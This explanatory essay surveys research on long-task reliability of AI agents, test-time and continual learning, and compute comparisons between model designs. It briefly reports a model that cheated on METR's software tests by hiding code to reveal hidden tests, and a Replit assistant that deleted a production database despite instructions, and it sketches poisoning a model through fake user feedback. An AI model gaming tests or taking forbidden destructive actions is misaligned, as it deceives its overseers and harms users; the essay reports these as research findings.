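Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used a small autoregressive model to solve the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle in 1,048,575 steps. In this puzzle, the player moves disks one at a time between three pegs without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

The MAKER system makes a fresh call to the model for every move. The model, GPT-4.1 mini, receives only the strategy, the current position and the previous move. It returns the next move and the resulting position, which MAKER passes to the next call. Because no call includes a long history, the model can't condition on a long series of errors.

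MAKER also samples several answers for each move and accepts one when it leads every other answer by k votes. If the model is right with probability p and its errors all agree on one wrong answer (the worst case), the vote is right with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

With the 1% error rate from LeCun's formula, requiring a lead of three votes gives about a 34% chance of completing all 1,048,575 moves, and a lead of four raises this to 99%. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a task a thousand times longer needs only a few more votes per step.

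Voting helps only if the model doesn't keep making the same mistake. In two runs on 10,000 random moves, no move went wrong both times. Meyerson and colleagues also discarded any answer that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because the error rate rose from about 1 in 1,000 to around 1 in 10 when answers ran long. With a required lead of three votes, MAKER made every move correctly, although one move took 18 rounds of voting.

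Voting has to happen after each small step. Sinha and colleagues found that a majority vote over whole answers helped only slightly. At 99% accuracy per step, only 37% of 100-step answers and almost no 1,000-step answers are entirely right, so there are few correct answers to vote for.

MAKER shows that token-by-token generation can be extremely reliable over a long task under unusually good conditions. The researchers supplied the strategy and divided the task into steps, and each position contained everything the model needed for the next move. Few jobs meet these conditions. A programmer who discovers that an early design decision was wrong, for example, may need information from hundreds of steps back. A model that is given only the current position also cannot detect that an earlier step went wrong. *LEAD* (2026), which tests isolated steps on Tower of Hanoi and another puzzle, tries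 to remove this "no-recovery bottleneck".

### The half-life model

METR's time horizons cover a wider range of work, mostly in software. METR measures how long people take to do each task, then fits a curve relating that time to an agent's success rate. The 50% time horizon is the human completion time at which the fitted success rate is 50%.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human work. Its success rate on a task of length t is then

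2^(−t/h)

where h is the 50% horizon, or half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with an even chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

The model also predicts that the 80% horizon should be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32 times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about one seventieth of it. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR measured 15 minutes at 80% and 59 minutes at 50%, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. But METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that 80% horizons were generally four to six times shorter than 50% ones, a ratio of 0.17 to 0.25.

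Claude Opus 4.5 was much further from the half-life model's prediction. On METR's original suite, it had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, a ratio of 0.09. The predicted 80% horizon was about 93 minutes.

In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord gave up the constant rate. He adopted a Weibull curve, which has one more parameter:

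success rate = exp(−(t/s)ᵏ)

Here, s sets the time scale. If k = 1, the risk of failure per minute is constant; if k is below 1, the risk appears to fall as the task goes on. An analysis of METR's data put k at about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. With k = 0.6, the 80% horizon is 0.15 times the 50% horizon, which is closer to most of METR's results but still too high for Opus 4.5. Ord was puzzled that Opus 4.5's k was similar to the other agents', and thought noise might be the reason.

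The choice of curve matters most at high success rates. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours, the half-life model gives a 99% horizon of about 14 minutes, and a Weibull curve with k = 0.6 gives less than one minute. METR's curve, the log-logistic, fits about as well as the Weibull but predicts a 99% horizon 20 times longer. METR does not have enough data to measure even 95% horizons with confidence.

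### Tasks of equal length and unequal difficulty

The apparent fall in risk could come from differences between tasks, even if the risk within each task is constant. An agent may find one two-hour task routine and another nearly impossible. As tasks get longer, a larger share of its successes come from the kinds of work it finds easy, so the average risk appears to fall. If the risk does fall within each task, that would be good news, because it would suggest that agents that get through the early part are likely to finish.

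Suppose an agent has a half-life of 30 minutes on 40% of tasks and 18 hours on the other 60%. Across the whole suite, its 80% horizon is 28 minutes and its 50% horizon is 4 hours 46 minutes. These are almost exactly Opus 4.5's figures, even though the imaginary agent's failure rate is constant within each task. The numbers are made up to fit, but they show that a ratio of 0.09 doesn't rule out constant risk within tasks. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his first paper.

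Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that curves like METR's cannot show whether the risk of failure falls during a task or tasks simply vary in difficulty. Running the same task twice can help, because both runs have the same difficulty. If each task has a constant risk, the chance that two runs of a one-hour task both succeed equals the average success rate on two-hour tasks. Two successes are less likely than that if risk falls during tasks, and more likely if it rises.

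Differences between tasks are clearly large. Zhao cites an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian in which an agent's runs of the same task all had the same outcome 83% of the time, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. Zhao applied the two-run test to METR's data and found no evidence that risk falls within tasks. For the five strongest models in the original suite, including Opus 4.5, the results pointed to rising risk, which self-conditioning would produce.

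That second finding is fragile. In METR's newer suite, it held for only three of the five strong models for which Zhao could compare runs launched at different times. It disappeared for all ten strong models when Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed with human testers. The apparent rise in risk could also mean that, as tasks get longer, their difficulty for AI grows faster than the time humans need to complete them. To settle this, researchers would need to run the same task repeatedly at several lengths.

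### METR's current horizons

The 50% horizons have grown quickly despite these uncertainties. The table combines figures from Lee's (2026) *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* with newer ones from The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

| Model | 50% time horizon | Limits of the measurement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 4 minutes | |
| o1 (2024) | 40 minutes | |
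| GPT-5 (2025) | 3 hours | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | 12 hours | Confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | At least 16 hours | Only five of METR's 228 tasks are this long |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) | 11.3 to over 270 hours | Depends on how METR counts cheating |

METR (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, the model revealed the hidden tests by hiding code in its intermediate submissions. METR does not consider any of its estimates for the model reliable. In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5's capabilities on five tasks chosen for AI research, including a competition to train a small language model quickly.

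In November, METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. It adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models kept improving on tasks where a program could check the result, but they were weaker at judgment. METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

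Agents can now sometimes complete tasks that take people more than a day of work. But users can't infer much from a 50% horizon about how often an agent will finish an ordinary task without supervision.

### Measuring reliability separately

Researchers at Princeton have tried to measure reliability apart from average accuracy. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, define twelve measures in four groups:

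- Consistency: whether repeated runs give the same result, by similar steps and at similar cost.
- Robustness: whether the agent copes with tool failures, changed data formats and reworded instructions.
- Predictability: whether its stated confidence matches its success.
- Safety: how often it breaks rules, and how much harm results.

Their measure of consistent outcomes averages (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the agent's success rate on a task. Suppose two agents each succeed in 80% of attempts. One always solves the same 80% of tasks and always fails the rest, so it scores 1. The other has an 80% chance on every task, so it scores 0.36. The first agent succeeds five times in a row on 80% of tasks, and the second on about 33%.

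Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, released from early 2024 to mid-2026, on web research and customer service tasks, running each task five times. Accuracy rose much more than overall reliability, which improved only slightly on the research tasks and moderately in customer service. Recent models were better at estimating their chance of success and broke fewer rules. However, many still failed when the researchers merely reworded an instruction, and larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones.

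The consistency score may understate progress. An agent that fails a task every time scores 1 on it, while a better agent that solves it half the time scores 0. The study also used only one harness per benchmark, and it used only 26 customer-service tasks because the full set contained many grading errors. The results are good evidence that higher accuracy doesn't automatically bring reliability, but weaker evidence that reliability has barely improved.

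### Generation, training and the outside world

Token-by-token generation seems to be a small part of the problem. The models that resisted self-conditioning generate text token by token, as do those that didn't and the model inside MAKER. Changing the order of generation also wouldn't remove the need to act in sequence. An agent that books a flight has to search before it can choose and choose before it can pay. If LeCun's formula applies to these actions, it also applies to those of an agent built on a diffusion model or a JEPA.

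People also fail more often on longer tasks. In METR's tests, they succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks. If their risk of failure had stayed constant throughout a task, their success rate on 12-hour tasks would have been about 0.4%, but it was more than 20%. Ord suggests that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, though the figures also mix people of different ability.

Training has a larger effect, at least on self-conditioning, and so does the harness, because it controls which earlier mistakes the model sees. The environment largely determines whether recovery is possible. A coding agent can run its tests, see an error and fix it. It is much harder to undo a mistake like the one Rabanser and colleagues cite, in which an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions not to. METR's 2025 paper found that newer agents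 adapted better to mistakes but still struggled where feedback was unclear or they had to look for the relevant information themselves.

Comparisons with rival approaches would help to separate these causes. In the running-total experiments, Qwen3-Next, which combines ordinary attention with layers that keep a fixed-size memory, handled more steps in one turn than larger models that used only attention. That suggests the network's architecture matters for long tasks, but Qwen3-Next still generates one token at a time, so its result doesn't test LeCun's remedy. Rabanser and colleagues tested only models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, so their results don't include a JEPA either.

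## Can a pretrained model keep learning while it works?

An agent that learned from its mistakes would not have to repeat them on every project. But nearly all deployed language models have fixed weights, so an agent loses what it worked out in one session unless the harness saves it for the next.

Developers keep the weights fixed for practical reasons. One copy can serve thousands of users, and a chip that has loaded the weights can apply them to many requests at once. Updating the weights takes extra memory and computation, and each update changes a model that the developer has already tested. Next-token prediction doesn't require fixed weights. Every token that a user or a tool supplies could serve as a training target, as in pretraining.

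### Three places for new experience

New experience can go into the context, into an external memory such as a folder of notes or a searchable database, or into the weights.

| Place | What it can hold | How fast it changes | Cost in use | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context | Exact text, up to the context window | At once | Every new token needs comparisons with the stored ones | The model overlooks or misapplies something, or the text runs out of room |
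| External memory | Almost any amount of text | As soon as the harness writes an entry | A search, plus the tokens it brings back | The search misses the right entry, or the entry is out of date |
| Weights | Skills and compressed knowledge, with no clear limit | After one or more training steps | No room in the context, but training and often a separate copy | New learning damages old abilities, and exact details get lost |

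An external memory helps only when the harness copies the right entry back into the context, so it shares some of the context's limits, such as limited space. In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026), an agent worked through 22 bugs in one code repository, with room for about 76,000 tokens of its past attempts. By the last bug, records from only about six of the 21 earlier ones still fitted.

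Knowledge stored in the weights avoids this problem because it takes up no room in the context. But changing the weights creates two difficulties, which people often confuse. In catastrophic forgetting, a network loses old abilities as it learns new ones. In loss of plasticity, it becomes worse at learning anything new. Either can happen without the other, since a network reset to random weights every night forgets everything but can still learn, while a frozen network keeps its old abilities but can't learn new ones.

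### Catastrophic forgetting

Forgetting follows from the way training works. Let g_old be the gradient of the loss on some old text, meaning the direction in which changing the weights raises that loss fastest, and let g_new be the same for a new text. A small training step of size η on the new text changes the old loss by about

−η × (g_old · g_new)

If a network has two weights, with g_old = (1, −2) and g_new = (1, 1), the step lowers the new loss by about 2η. But the dot product is −1, so the old loss rises by about η, and the new text's loss doesn't include that increase. In pretraining, old and new texts are mixed together, so training on each text keeps correcting the damage done by training on the others. An agent that learns from its work in the order it happens doesn't get this correction unless somebody mixes old examples back in.

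Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consolidating Language Models*, measured the damage in a model with 7 billion parameters. For each of 100 short passages in turn, the model trained for ten rounds on a list of implications that another model had written. It then answered questions without seeing the passage. The table gives its accuracy just after training on each passage's list, and its accuracy on the earlier passages after training on all 100 lists.

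| Method | Just after studying | After all 100 passages |
|---|---|---|
| No updates at all | 28.2% | 28.2% |
| SEAL, an earlier self-updating method | 13.7% | 1.3% |
| SCoL without a penalty for forgetting | 34.3% | 14.6% |
| SCoL | 35.4% | 20.5% |
| Always updating the last ten layers | 28.8% | 20.1% |

In SCoL, the model selects up to ten of its 28 layers, and the update changes only those. A preparatory training stage teaches it to choose well. For each passage, the system tries ten choices and keeps the one with the highest score, which is the accuracy on the current passage minus the average drop in accuracy on earlier ones.

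SCoL retained far more than SEAL. More importantly, the model in the first row, which had never studied the passages, answered more questions correctly than any model that had studied all of them in sequence. Selecting which layers to update also added very little retention, since always updating the last ten did almost as well. SEAL's first figure shows that, on average, the model did worse on a passage it had just studied than it would have done with no training, which suggests that the updates had damaged something more general than its memory of particular passages.

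Wang and colleagues also split long documents into segments of 2,048 tokens and trained the model on each segment in turn. For documents of 32,000 to 64,000 tokens, plain sequential training gave 23.0% accuracy on the final question, compared with 29.5% for a model that hadn't seen the document. SCoL reached 37.0%, and putting the whole document in the context gave 35.5%. This group had only 20 documents, so SCoL's small lead over putting the document in the context means little, but the failure of plain sequential training matches the first experiment.

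### Loss of plasticity

The main evidence on plasticity comes from *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (*Nature*, 2024). Dohare and colleagues turned ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, into a long series of small tasks. For each task, a network used 1,200 training images to learn to distinguish two kinds of object, then moved on to another pair. A thousand kinds of object give almost 500,000 pairs, so the series could run for thousands of tasks without a repeat.

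The test measured only how well the network learned the current pair, so forgetting earlier pairs did not count against it. Accuracy still fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the level of a linear model. The later tasks were no harder, but the network had changed. More of its units had stopped responding to any input, its weights had grown, and its internal representations had become less varied.

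Continual backpropagation, the remedy that Dohare and colleagues propose, adds one operation to ordinary training:

1. For each unit, keep a running score of how much it contributes, based on the size of its output and of its outgoing weights.
2. At intervals, pick a very small share of the units with the lowest scores, leaving out recently replaced ones.
3. Give those units new random incoming weights, and set their outgoing weights to zero so that the replacement doesn't disturb the network's current output.

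At a replacement rate of one in 10,000 per step, a layer of 1,000 units gets one fresh unit every ten steps. With these replacements, accuracy stayed high throughout the series. Standard RL declined in a similar way when it controlled a simulated walking robot and the ground's friction kept changing, and replacing units had a similar benefit.

Dohare and colleagues conclude that gradient descent is not enough for lasting learning, which also needs a continual source of randomness. Richard Sutton, one of the group, has based an agent design on continual learning. The group's conclusion may be too strong. Lyle and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks*, found that combining layer normalisation with weight decay preserved plasticity well on a range of changing tasks. Developers commonly use versions of both techniques in language models.

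The Nature experiments also used small networks that started from random weights, so they don't show whether a large pretrained model would lose plasticity, or after how many updates. Continual backpropagation does nothing to prevent forgetting, which looks like the more urgent problem for a pretrained model because most of its value lies in what it has already learned.

### Training on the text being read

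Test-time training changes some of the weights while the model reads. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, use the ordinary next-token loss for this. The system cuts the text into chunks of about 1,000 tokens. It predicts the tokens of chunk i with the current weights Wᵢ₋₁, and then takes one training step on that chunk:

Wᵢ = Wᵢ₋₁ − η × (gradient of the average loss on chunk i)

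The model then uses the new weights to predict the next chunk. Because it predicts each chunk before training on it, that training can't influence its predictions for the same chunk.

This inner update has long been known as dynamic evaluation, and its results have been modest. Ordinary pretraining optimizes the starting weights W₀ to predict well without further updates, but such weights may not improve quickly when trained further. Tandon and colleagues therefore add an outer training stage. For each training text, the system runs all the inner updates, averages the loss over the chunks, each measured with the weights at that point, and adjusts W₀ to lower the average. This adjustment requires gradients of gradients, because changing W₀ also changes each later update.

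A toy experiment by Tandon and colleagues shows how much the outer training matters. They removed attention from a small transformer, leaving it with no memory beyond the latest token. Inner updates helped only slightly when the model had been trained conventionally, but after the outer training, the same updates made it predict almost as well as a transformer with full attention.

The full-scale version limits attention to a sliding window of about the last 8,000 tokens. Older tokens can influence the output only through the weights. The inner updates change the feedforward layers in the last quarter of the network's blocks. Each of those blocks also gets a second feedforward layer that stays fixed, to protect what the model learned in pretraining.

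With 3 billion parameters and 164 billion training tokens, the model had a lower next-token loss than one with full attention at every length up to 128,000 tokens. It also processed a prompt of that length 2.7 times as fast. The same attention window without test-time training had the highest loss of all the methods at that length, so the updates carried useful information forward. But they don't explain the model's whole lead over full attention, because part of it was already present in the first 1,000 tokens, before any update. Tandon and colleagues suggest that the starting weights can specialise in the beginning of a text because updated weights will process the rest.

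The results are different for exact recall. In one test, the model has to find a pass key hidden in a long text. The last column of the table gives the share of the text that fits in the sliding window.

| Length of text | Full attention | Test-time training | Share inside the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8K tokens | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 16K | 100% | 46% | 50% |
| 32K | 100% | 24% | 25% |
| 64K | 100% | 13% | 12.5% |
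| 128K | 99% | 6% | 6.25% |

The second and third columns of percentages are nearly the same. The model seems to find the key when it is inside the window and almost never otherwise, so the updated weights contributed essentially nothing to this kind of recall. Tandon and colleagues expected a weakness here, because compression drops details that look irrelevant. That is acceptable for an agent that can look the detail up again, but not for one that needs a file name or an account number from an hour ago and has no record of it.

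Training was also 3.4 times slower than for a transformer with full attention at a length of 8,000 tokens, where most pretraining takes place. Tandon and colleagues hope to speed up training with better software, or by starting from an ordinary pretrained model and adding the outer stage at the end, but they tried neither.

### Adapting a model that already exists

Feng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *In-Place Test-Time Training*, start from an existing model. They add no new memory layer, and instead let one matrix in some of the feedforward layers change during reading. For each token, the network produces an internal vector z, and the system forms a target vector v from the tokens that follow. After each chunk, it adds the products of these vectors to the matrix W:

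W ← W + η × (sum of v zᵀ over the chunk)

Suppose a telephone number follows a name early in a document. If the name appears again and produces a similar vector z′, the addition shifts the layer's output by η(z · z′)v, towards what followed the name last time. If an unrelated word produces a z′ at right angles to z, the shift is zero. Feng and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that taking the target from the next token raises the score of the correct continuation, while taking it from the current token, as earlier methods did, has almost no effect. Because the updates add up, the system can compute them for many chunks in parallel.

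The model still needs further training to make use of such updates. Feng and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on about 35 billion more tokens and compared it with a copy that had the same training but no test-time updates. On RULER, a set of long-text tasks such as finding hidden facts and tracking variables, accuracy at 64,000 tokens was 78.7% with the updates and 74.3% without. At 128,000 tokens it was 77.0% with them and 74.8% without, but at 4,000 tokens the updates lowered it slightly. Two larger models also improved, by two or three points at 64,000 tokens. The updates hardly reduced reading speed.

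*Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (Ouyang, Cai and Hu, 2026) reports a less favourable result from its own run of the in-place method. It also proposes a different target, the network's internal state at the next position. The table gives average RULER accuracy at context lengths from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens.

| Model | As released | Extra training only | In-place method | New target | Extra tokens |
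|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.8% | 49.9% | 51.8% | 59.7% | 0.4 billion |
| Mistral 7B | 70.6% | 62.9% | 62.2% | 73.6% | 0.1 billion |
| Qwen3 4B | 81.9% | 77.7% | 77.3% | 86.0% | 2 billion |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 68.6% | 68.9% | 66.9% | 71.4% | 0.2 billion |

The in-place method made all four models worse than they were on release. But extra training without the method made the three larger models worse by about the same amount, and the runs used at most 2 billion tokens, while Feng and colleagues used 35 billion. The comparison shows that a short conversion can fail, but it does not refute the original result.

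Ouyang and colleagues credit their gains to the new target, but their method also benefits from how it updates the matrix. Before the model answers, the system solves a regression over up to 8,192 tokens of the prompt to find the best single change to the matrix. When they replaced the regression with a plain sum of products, Llama's average fell to 12.6%. The target also matters, since it beat three others on Qwen3 4B with the same update method, but it needs the regression to work. On 215 questions about real long documents, the full method raised Llama's accuracy from 25.6% to 31.2%, or about 12 more correct answers.

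All three methods learn from the text through some form of next-token prediction, and Tandon and colleagues use exactly the pretraining loss. Next-token prediction therefore doesn't prevent a model from learning while it works. The main limitation is how long the learning lasts. Feng and colleagues reset the weights at the end of each document, and Ouyang and colleagues restore them after each answer. This avoids forgetting, but the model carries nothing over to later work.

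### Context and weights in working agents

In November 2026, Mirtaheri and colleagues compared storing an agent's experience across tasks in its context with storing it in its weights. They tested Qwen3.5-9B on 109 tasks in four settings: bugs in one code repository, file management through an app's API, measurements in a simulated laboratory, and faulty queries to one database. Each setting had 21 to 44 tasks, presented in five random orders.

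For each new task, the agent made 16 attempts, and only these counted towards its score. It then learned from the results, practised the same task again, learned from the practice, and went on to the next task. Agents learned by keeping records of past attempts in the context, by using GRPO to update a LoRA adapter (a small set of extra weights added to the fixed ones), or both. The table gives success rates without learning, with each method alone, and with the best combination.

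| Setting | No learning | Weights only | Best context method | Same method plus weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code repository | 13.4% | 21.8% | 33.4% | 37.6% |
| File management | 57.7% | 61.3% | 78.2% | 74.5% |
| Laboratory | 15.6% | 31.8% | 53.2% | 58.1% |
| Database | 28.5% | 33.1% | 32.7% | 36.3% |
| Average | 28.8% | 37.0% | 49.4% | 51.6% |

Using the context gave more than twice the improvement of updating the weights, and it required no training. Adding weight updates to the best context method raised the average by another 2.2 points. That gain on its own could be chance, because the two averages have standard errors of 1.0 and 1.3. However, weight updates raised the average under all four context methods tested. Under one of them, the gain was 6.3 points, with an improvement in all 20 sequences of tasks.

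The agents' behavior suggests why the two might complement each other. Agents with past attempts in their context looked up less documentation and searched less code because they already had examples of what worked. But they also skipped checks they still needed. In the database setting, they increasingly submitted a repair without running any queries first. With GRPO, which rewards only success on the current task, the agents went back to testing their queries while still avoiding needless lookups. Mirtaheri and colleagues note that they haven't shown that the extra checks caused the higher scores.

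The update method also matters. In self-distillation, the model sees a successful attempt or feedback on a failed one, and is then trained to respond the same way without that information. Used alone, self-distillation cut the success rate in file management from 57.7% to 44.8%.

These results favour the context for now, but the experiment had short sequences, one fairly small model and no attempt to equalise compute. The database setting, which had the longest sequence, was the only one where weights alone did at least as well as the context. By the end of that sequence, fewer than half of the earlier tasks fitted in the context under the two methods with a reported count, so weights may become more useful over months of work. The setup also made every kind of learning easier than it would be for an employee's assistant, which usually gets one attempt and a vague reply. The agent could attempt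 each task 32 times or more, in fresh copies of the environment, with an automatic grader.

Other comparisons disagree about whether a model learns better through its context or its weights. Mirtaheri and colleagues cite one in which rewriting the prompt beat RL on fixed training data, and another in which weight updates beat examples in the context on an adversarial instruction-following task. Two 2026 projects try to make such results comparable. Continual Learning Bench, by Asawa and colleagues, scores a system by its improvement over the same model with no accumulated experience, which separates learning from initial ability. According to Mirtaheri and colleagues, replaying the raw history could beat purpose-built memory systems on this benchmark. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, by Harrington and colleagues, compares prompting, supervised training and RL under one procedure,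 but its systems learn from curated data between stages rather than from their own daily work.

### Frequent retraining on user feedback

A company can also collect experience from all its users and use it to update one shared model often. Cursor described such a system in September 2025 for Tab, the model that suggests a programmer's next edit. Tab handled over 400 million requests a day, and users provided a training signal each time they accepted or rejected a suggestion.

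Cursor's example of a reward shows how this can teach a model when to stay silent. Let an accepted suggestion earn 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and no suggestion 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model does best if it makes a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The method needs feedback on the current version of the model, because older feedback concerns suggestions that the current version might not make. Cursor therefore had to release each new version before collecting data for the next step. The release and data collection together took one and a half to two hours.

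The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so the number of accepted suggestions per request hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Programmers gained mainly from fewer interruptions. This improvement is real but modest compared with what people usually mean by learning on the job. The shared model learned when programmers in general want a suggestion, but it had no separate weights for learning how one team organises its code.

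### Separate weights, repeated tests and unsafe data

Learning about one team would take separate weights for that team. A full copy of a model with 8 billion parameters takes 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, or 16 petabytes for a million users. An adapter is much smaller. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, a LoRA adapter of rank 32, the size that Mirtaheri and colleagues used, has

32 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 262,144 weights

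That is 1.6% of the matrix. If the share were the same throughout the model, adapters for a million users would take up about 250 terabytes, which a large company can easily store. Serving them is harder, because requests that need different weights are less efficient to process together, and each user's updates need separate training compute. Test-time training can require more memory per user than an adapter. In Tandon and colleagues' 760-million-parameter version, 88 million weights change as the model reads, so every open conversation needs its own copy of those weights, which make up more than a tenth of the model.

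Testing is a bigger problem, because a developer's safety and quality results apply only to the weights it tested. At Cursor's pace, it would have at least 12 new versions to test each day. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in success rate from 90% to 89%, at the usual 5% significance level, it would need about 15,000 independent attempts with each version. A few such drops in a row would matter to users, and they could occur on tasks the developer doesn't test. When Mirtaheri and colleagues moved agents that had learned in one setting to another, experience from elsewhere helped with the code repository but reduced success in file management. With a million separate adapters, the developer could test only a sample, or limit how far any adapter may change the model's behaviour.

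Data from users can also be hostile. Someone who wants a coding model to recommend an unsafe software package could use many accounts to accept every suggestion that includes it. A malicious instruction in a web page normally stops having an effect when the harness clears the context. If the agent saves the instruction to an external memory, it can affect later sessions, but a person can find the entry and delete it. If the model is trained on the instruction, the weights contain no entry to delete, so the safest remedy is to go back to an earlier version of the model and repeat the later training without the bad data, if someone knows which data was bad.

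Private information raises the same difficulty. A shared model that trains on one customer's code may reproduce parts of it for another. Separate adapters prevent this, and the developer can meet a deletion request by removing the adapter, but other customers then don't benefit from what the agent learned. An external memory is the better place for facts that must stay exact, private and easy to correct, even if weight updates come to require little compute.

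## How is one approach shown to be cheaper than another?

A model that updated its weights while it worked would save room in its context but need more training compute, so whether it would be cheaper depends on what one counts. People who compare approaches mean at least five things by "cheaper":

- Training compute: the FLOPs an approach needs to reach a given loss or test score.
- Data: the tokens, hours of video or practice attempts it needs. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), for example, compares networks of equal size by how many training tokens each needs for the same loss.
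- Cost per use: what the operator pays for each answer or finished task.
- Engineering effort: the staff time and trial runs needed to make the approach work.
- Energy: the electricity that training and use consume.

An approach can do better on one of these measures and worse on another. Diffusion language models need several times as much training compute as autoregressive models to reach the same loss. But *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) cites open diffusion models that generate text about 2.5 times as fast at comparable accuracy. It also cites studies in which diffusion models overtake autoregressive ones when data is scarce and has to be repeated in training.

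Suppose an autoregressive model costs $10 million to train and $1 per million tokens to run, while a diffusion model costs $40 million to train and $0.40 per million tokens to run. The diffusion model becomes cheaper overall after

$30 million ÷ $0.60 per million tokens = 50 trillion tokens

A large provider could reach that point, but a research group never would.

Engineering effort is easy to overlook because it has already been done for established approaches. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) searched for good training settings for a model with 1 billion parameters in *ArchSpace*, a public platform for testing new network designs. The search took about 11 times as much compute as a single run with the settings they chose. Anyone who trains a similar model can reuse those settings, but a very different design needs its own search.

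### Scaling laws and equal-compute runs

Most published comparisons measure training compute, because researchers can do this with small models and extrapolate. They rely on scaling laws, which are fitted formulas for how loss falls as models and datasets grow. The best-known formula comes from DeepMind's Chinchilla study of 2022:

L(N, D) = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, which remains however large the model and dataset become, because text is not perfectly predictable. Researchers estimate E, A, B, α and β from training runs.

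Training takes roughly 6 FLOPs per parameter per token, so on a fixed compute budget, a larger model must be trained on less data. With 10²⁰ FLOPs, a developer can train a model with 500 million parameters on 33 billion tokens, 1 billion on 17 billion tokens, or 2 billion on 8 billion tokens. A model can do badly because it has too few parameters or because it was trained on too little text, so a comparison is unfair if it uses a good size for one approach and a bad size for the other.

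The IsoFLOP method ("iso" means equal) avoids this. Wang, He and colleagues applied it in three steps:

1. They chose five compute budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOPs, and trained 7 to 10 model sizes at each one.
2. At each budget, they plotted the final loss against the logarithm of model size and fitted a parabola. Its lowest point gives the best loss for that budget.
3. They fitted a power law, L = aCᵇ, through the best losses, where C is the compute. For autoregressive models, the exponent b was −0.0618.

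Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* that the curve at each budget is not exactly a parabola. If model size and data affect the loss at different rates, the fitted minimum shifts even when the measurements contain no noise. They estimate that the method set the best number of training tokens for Meta's Llama 3 about 60% too high. This mistake would waste only 6.5% of the compute, because the loss changes little near its minimum. IsoFLOP fits should therefore be good enough to detect a twofold difference between approaches, but a claimed saving of 5% needs better evidence.

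### The compute multiple

The compute multiple is the ratio of the budgets at which two approaches reach the same loss. With an exponent of −0.06, doubling the compute lowers the loss by only about 4%, so a small difference in loss represents a large difference in compute. An approach whose loss is r times as high at the same budget needs r^(1/0.06) times as much compute to catch up:

- For a 1% higher loss, 1.01^(1/0.06) ≈ 1.18, or 18% more compute.
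- For a 10% higher loss, 1.10^(1/0.06) ≈ 4.9, or 4.9 times as much compute.

Small errors in predicted loss also correspond to larger errors in compute. When Wang, He and colleagues trained models at three times the largest compute budget in their fit, the losses were about 1.1% higher than predicted, equivalent to about 20% more compute. But the error was nearly the same for the autoregressive and diffusion models, so the gap between them was almost exactly as predicted.

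Their power law probably missed because it leaves out irreducible loss. This matters most when the gap in loss is large. Suppose the better approach has a loss of 2.5 nats, of which 1.9 are irreducible, and its curve is as steep at that point as before. A 1% higher loss still corresponds to 18% more compute, but a 10% higher loss now corresponds to about 4.0 times as much compute instead of 4.9.

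The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how one developer uses such curves, which include an irreducible loss. The developer tries each proposed change on a series of increasingly large models and calculates how much compute the old method would have needed to reach the new loss. It accepts the change only if the saving is reliable across sizes and the change doesn't make training less stable or reduce task scores.

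### Rankings that change with scale

A single compute multiple fully describes the difference between two approaches only if their loss curves fall at the same rate. Suppose one approach has an exponent of −0.06 and the other −0.05, and they have equal losses at 10¹⁵ FLOPs, so a test at that scale would find no difference. The steeper one's compute advantage then grows by a factor of 1.58 for every tenfold increase in compute and reaches 10 at 10²⁰ FLOPs.

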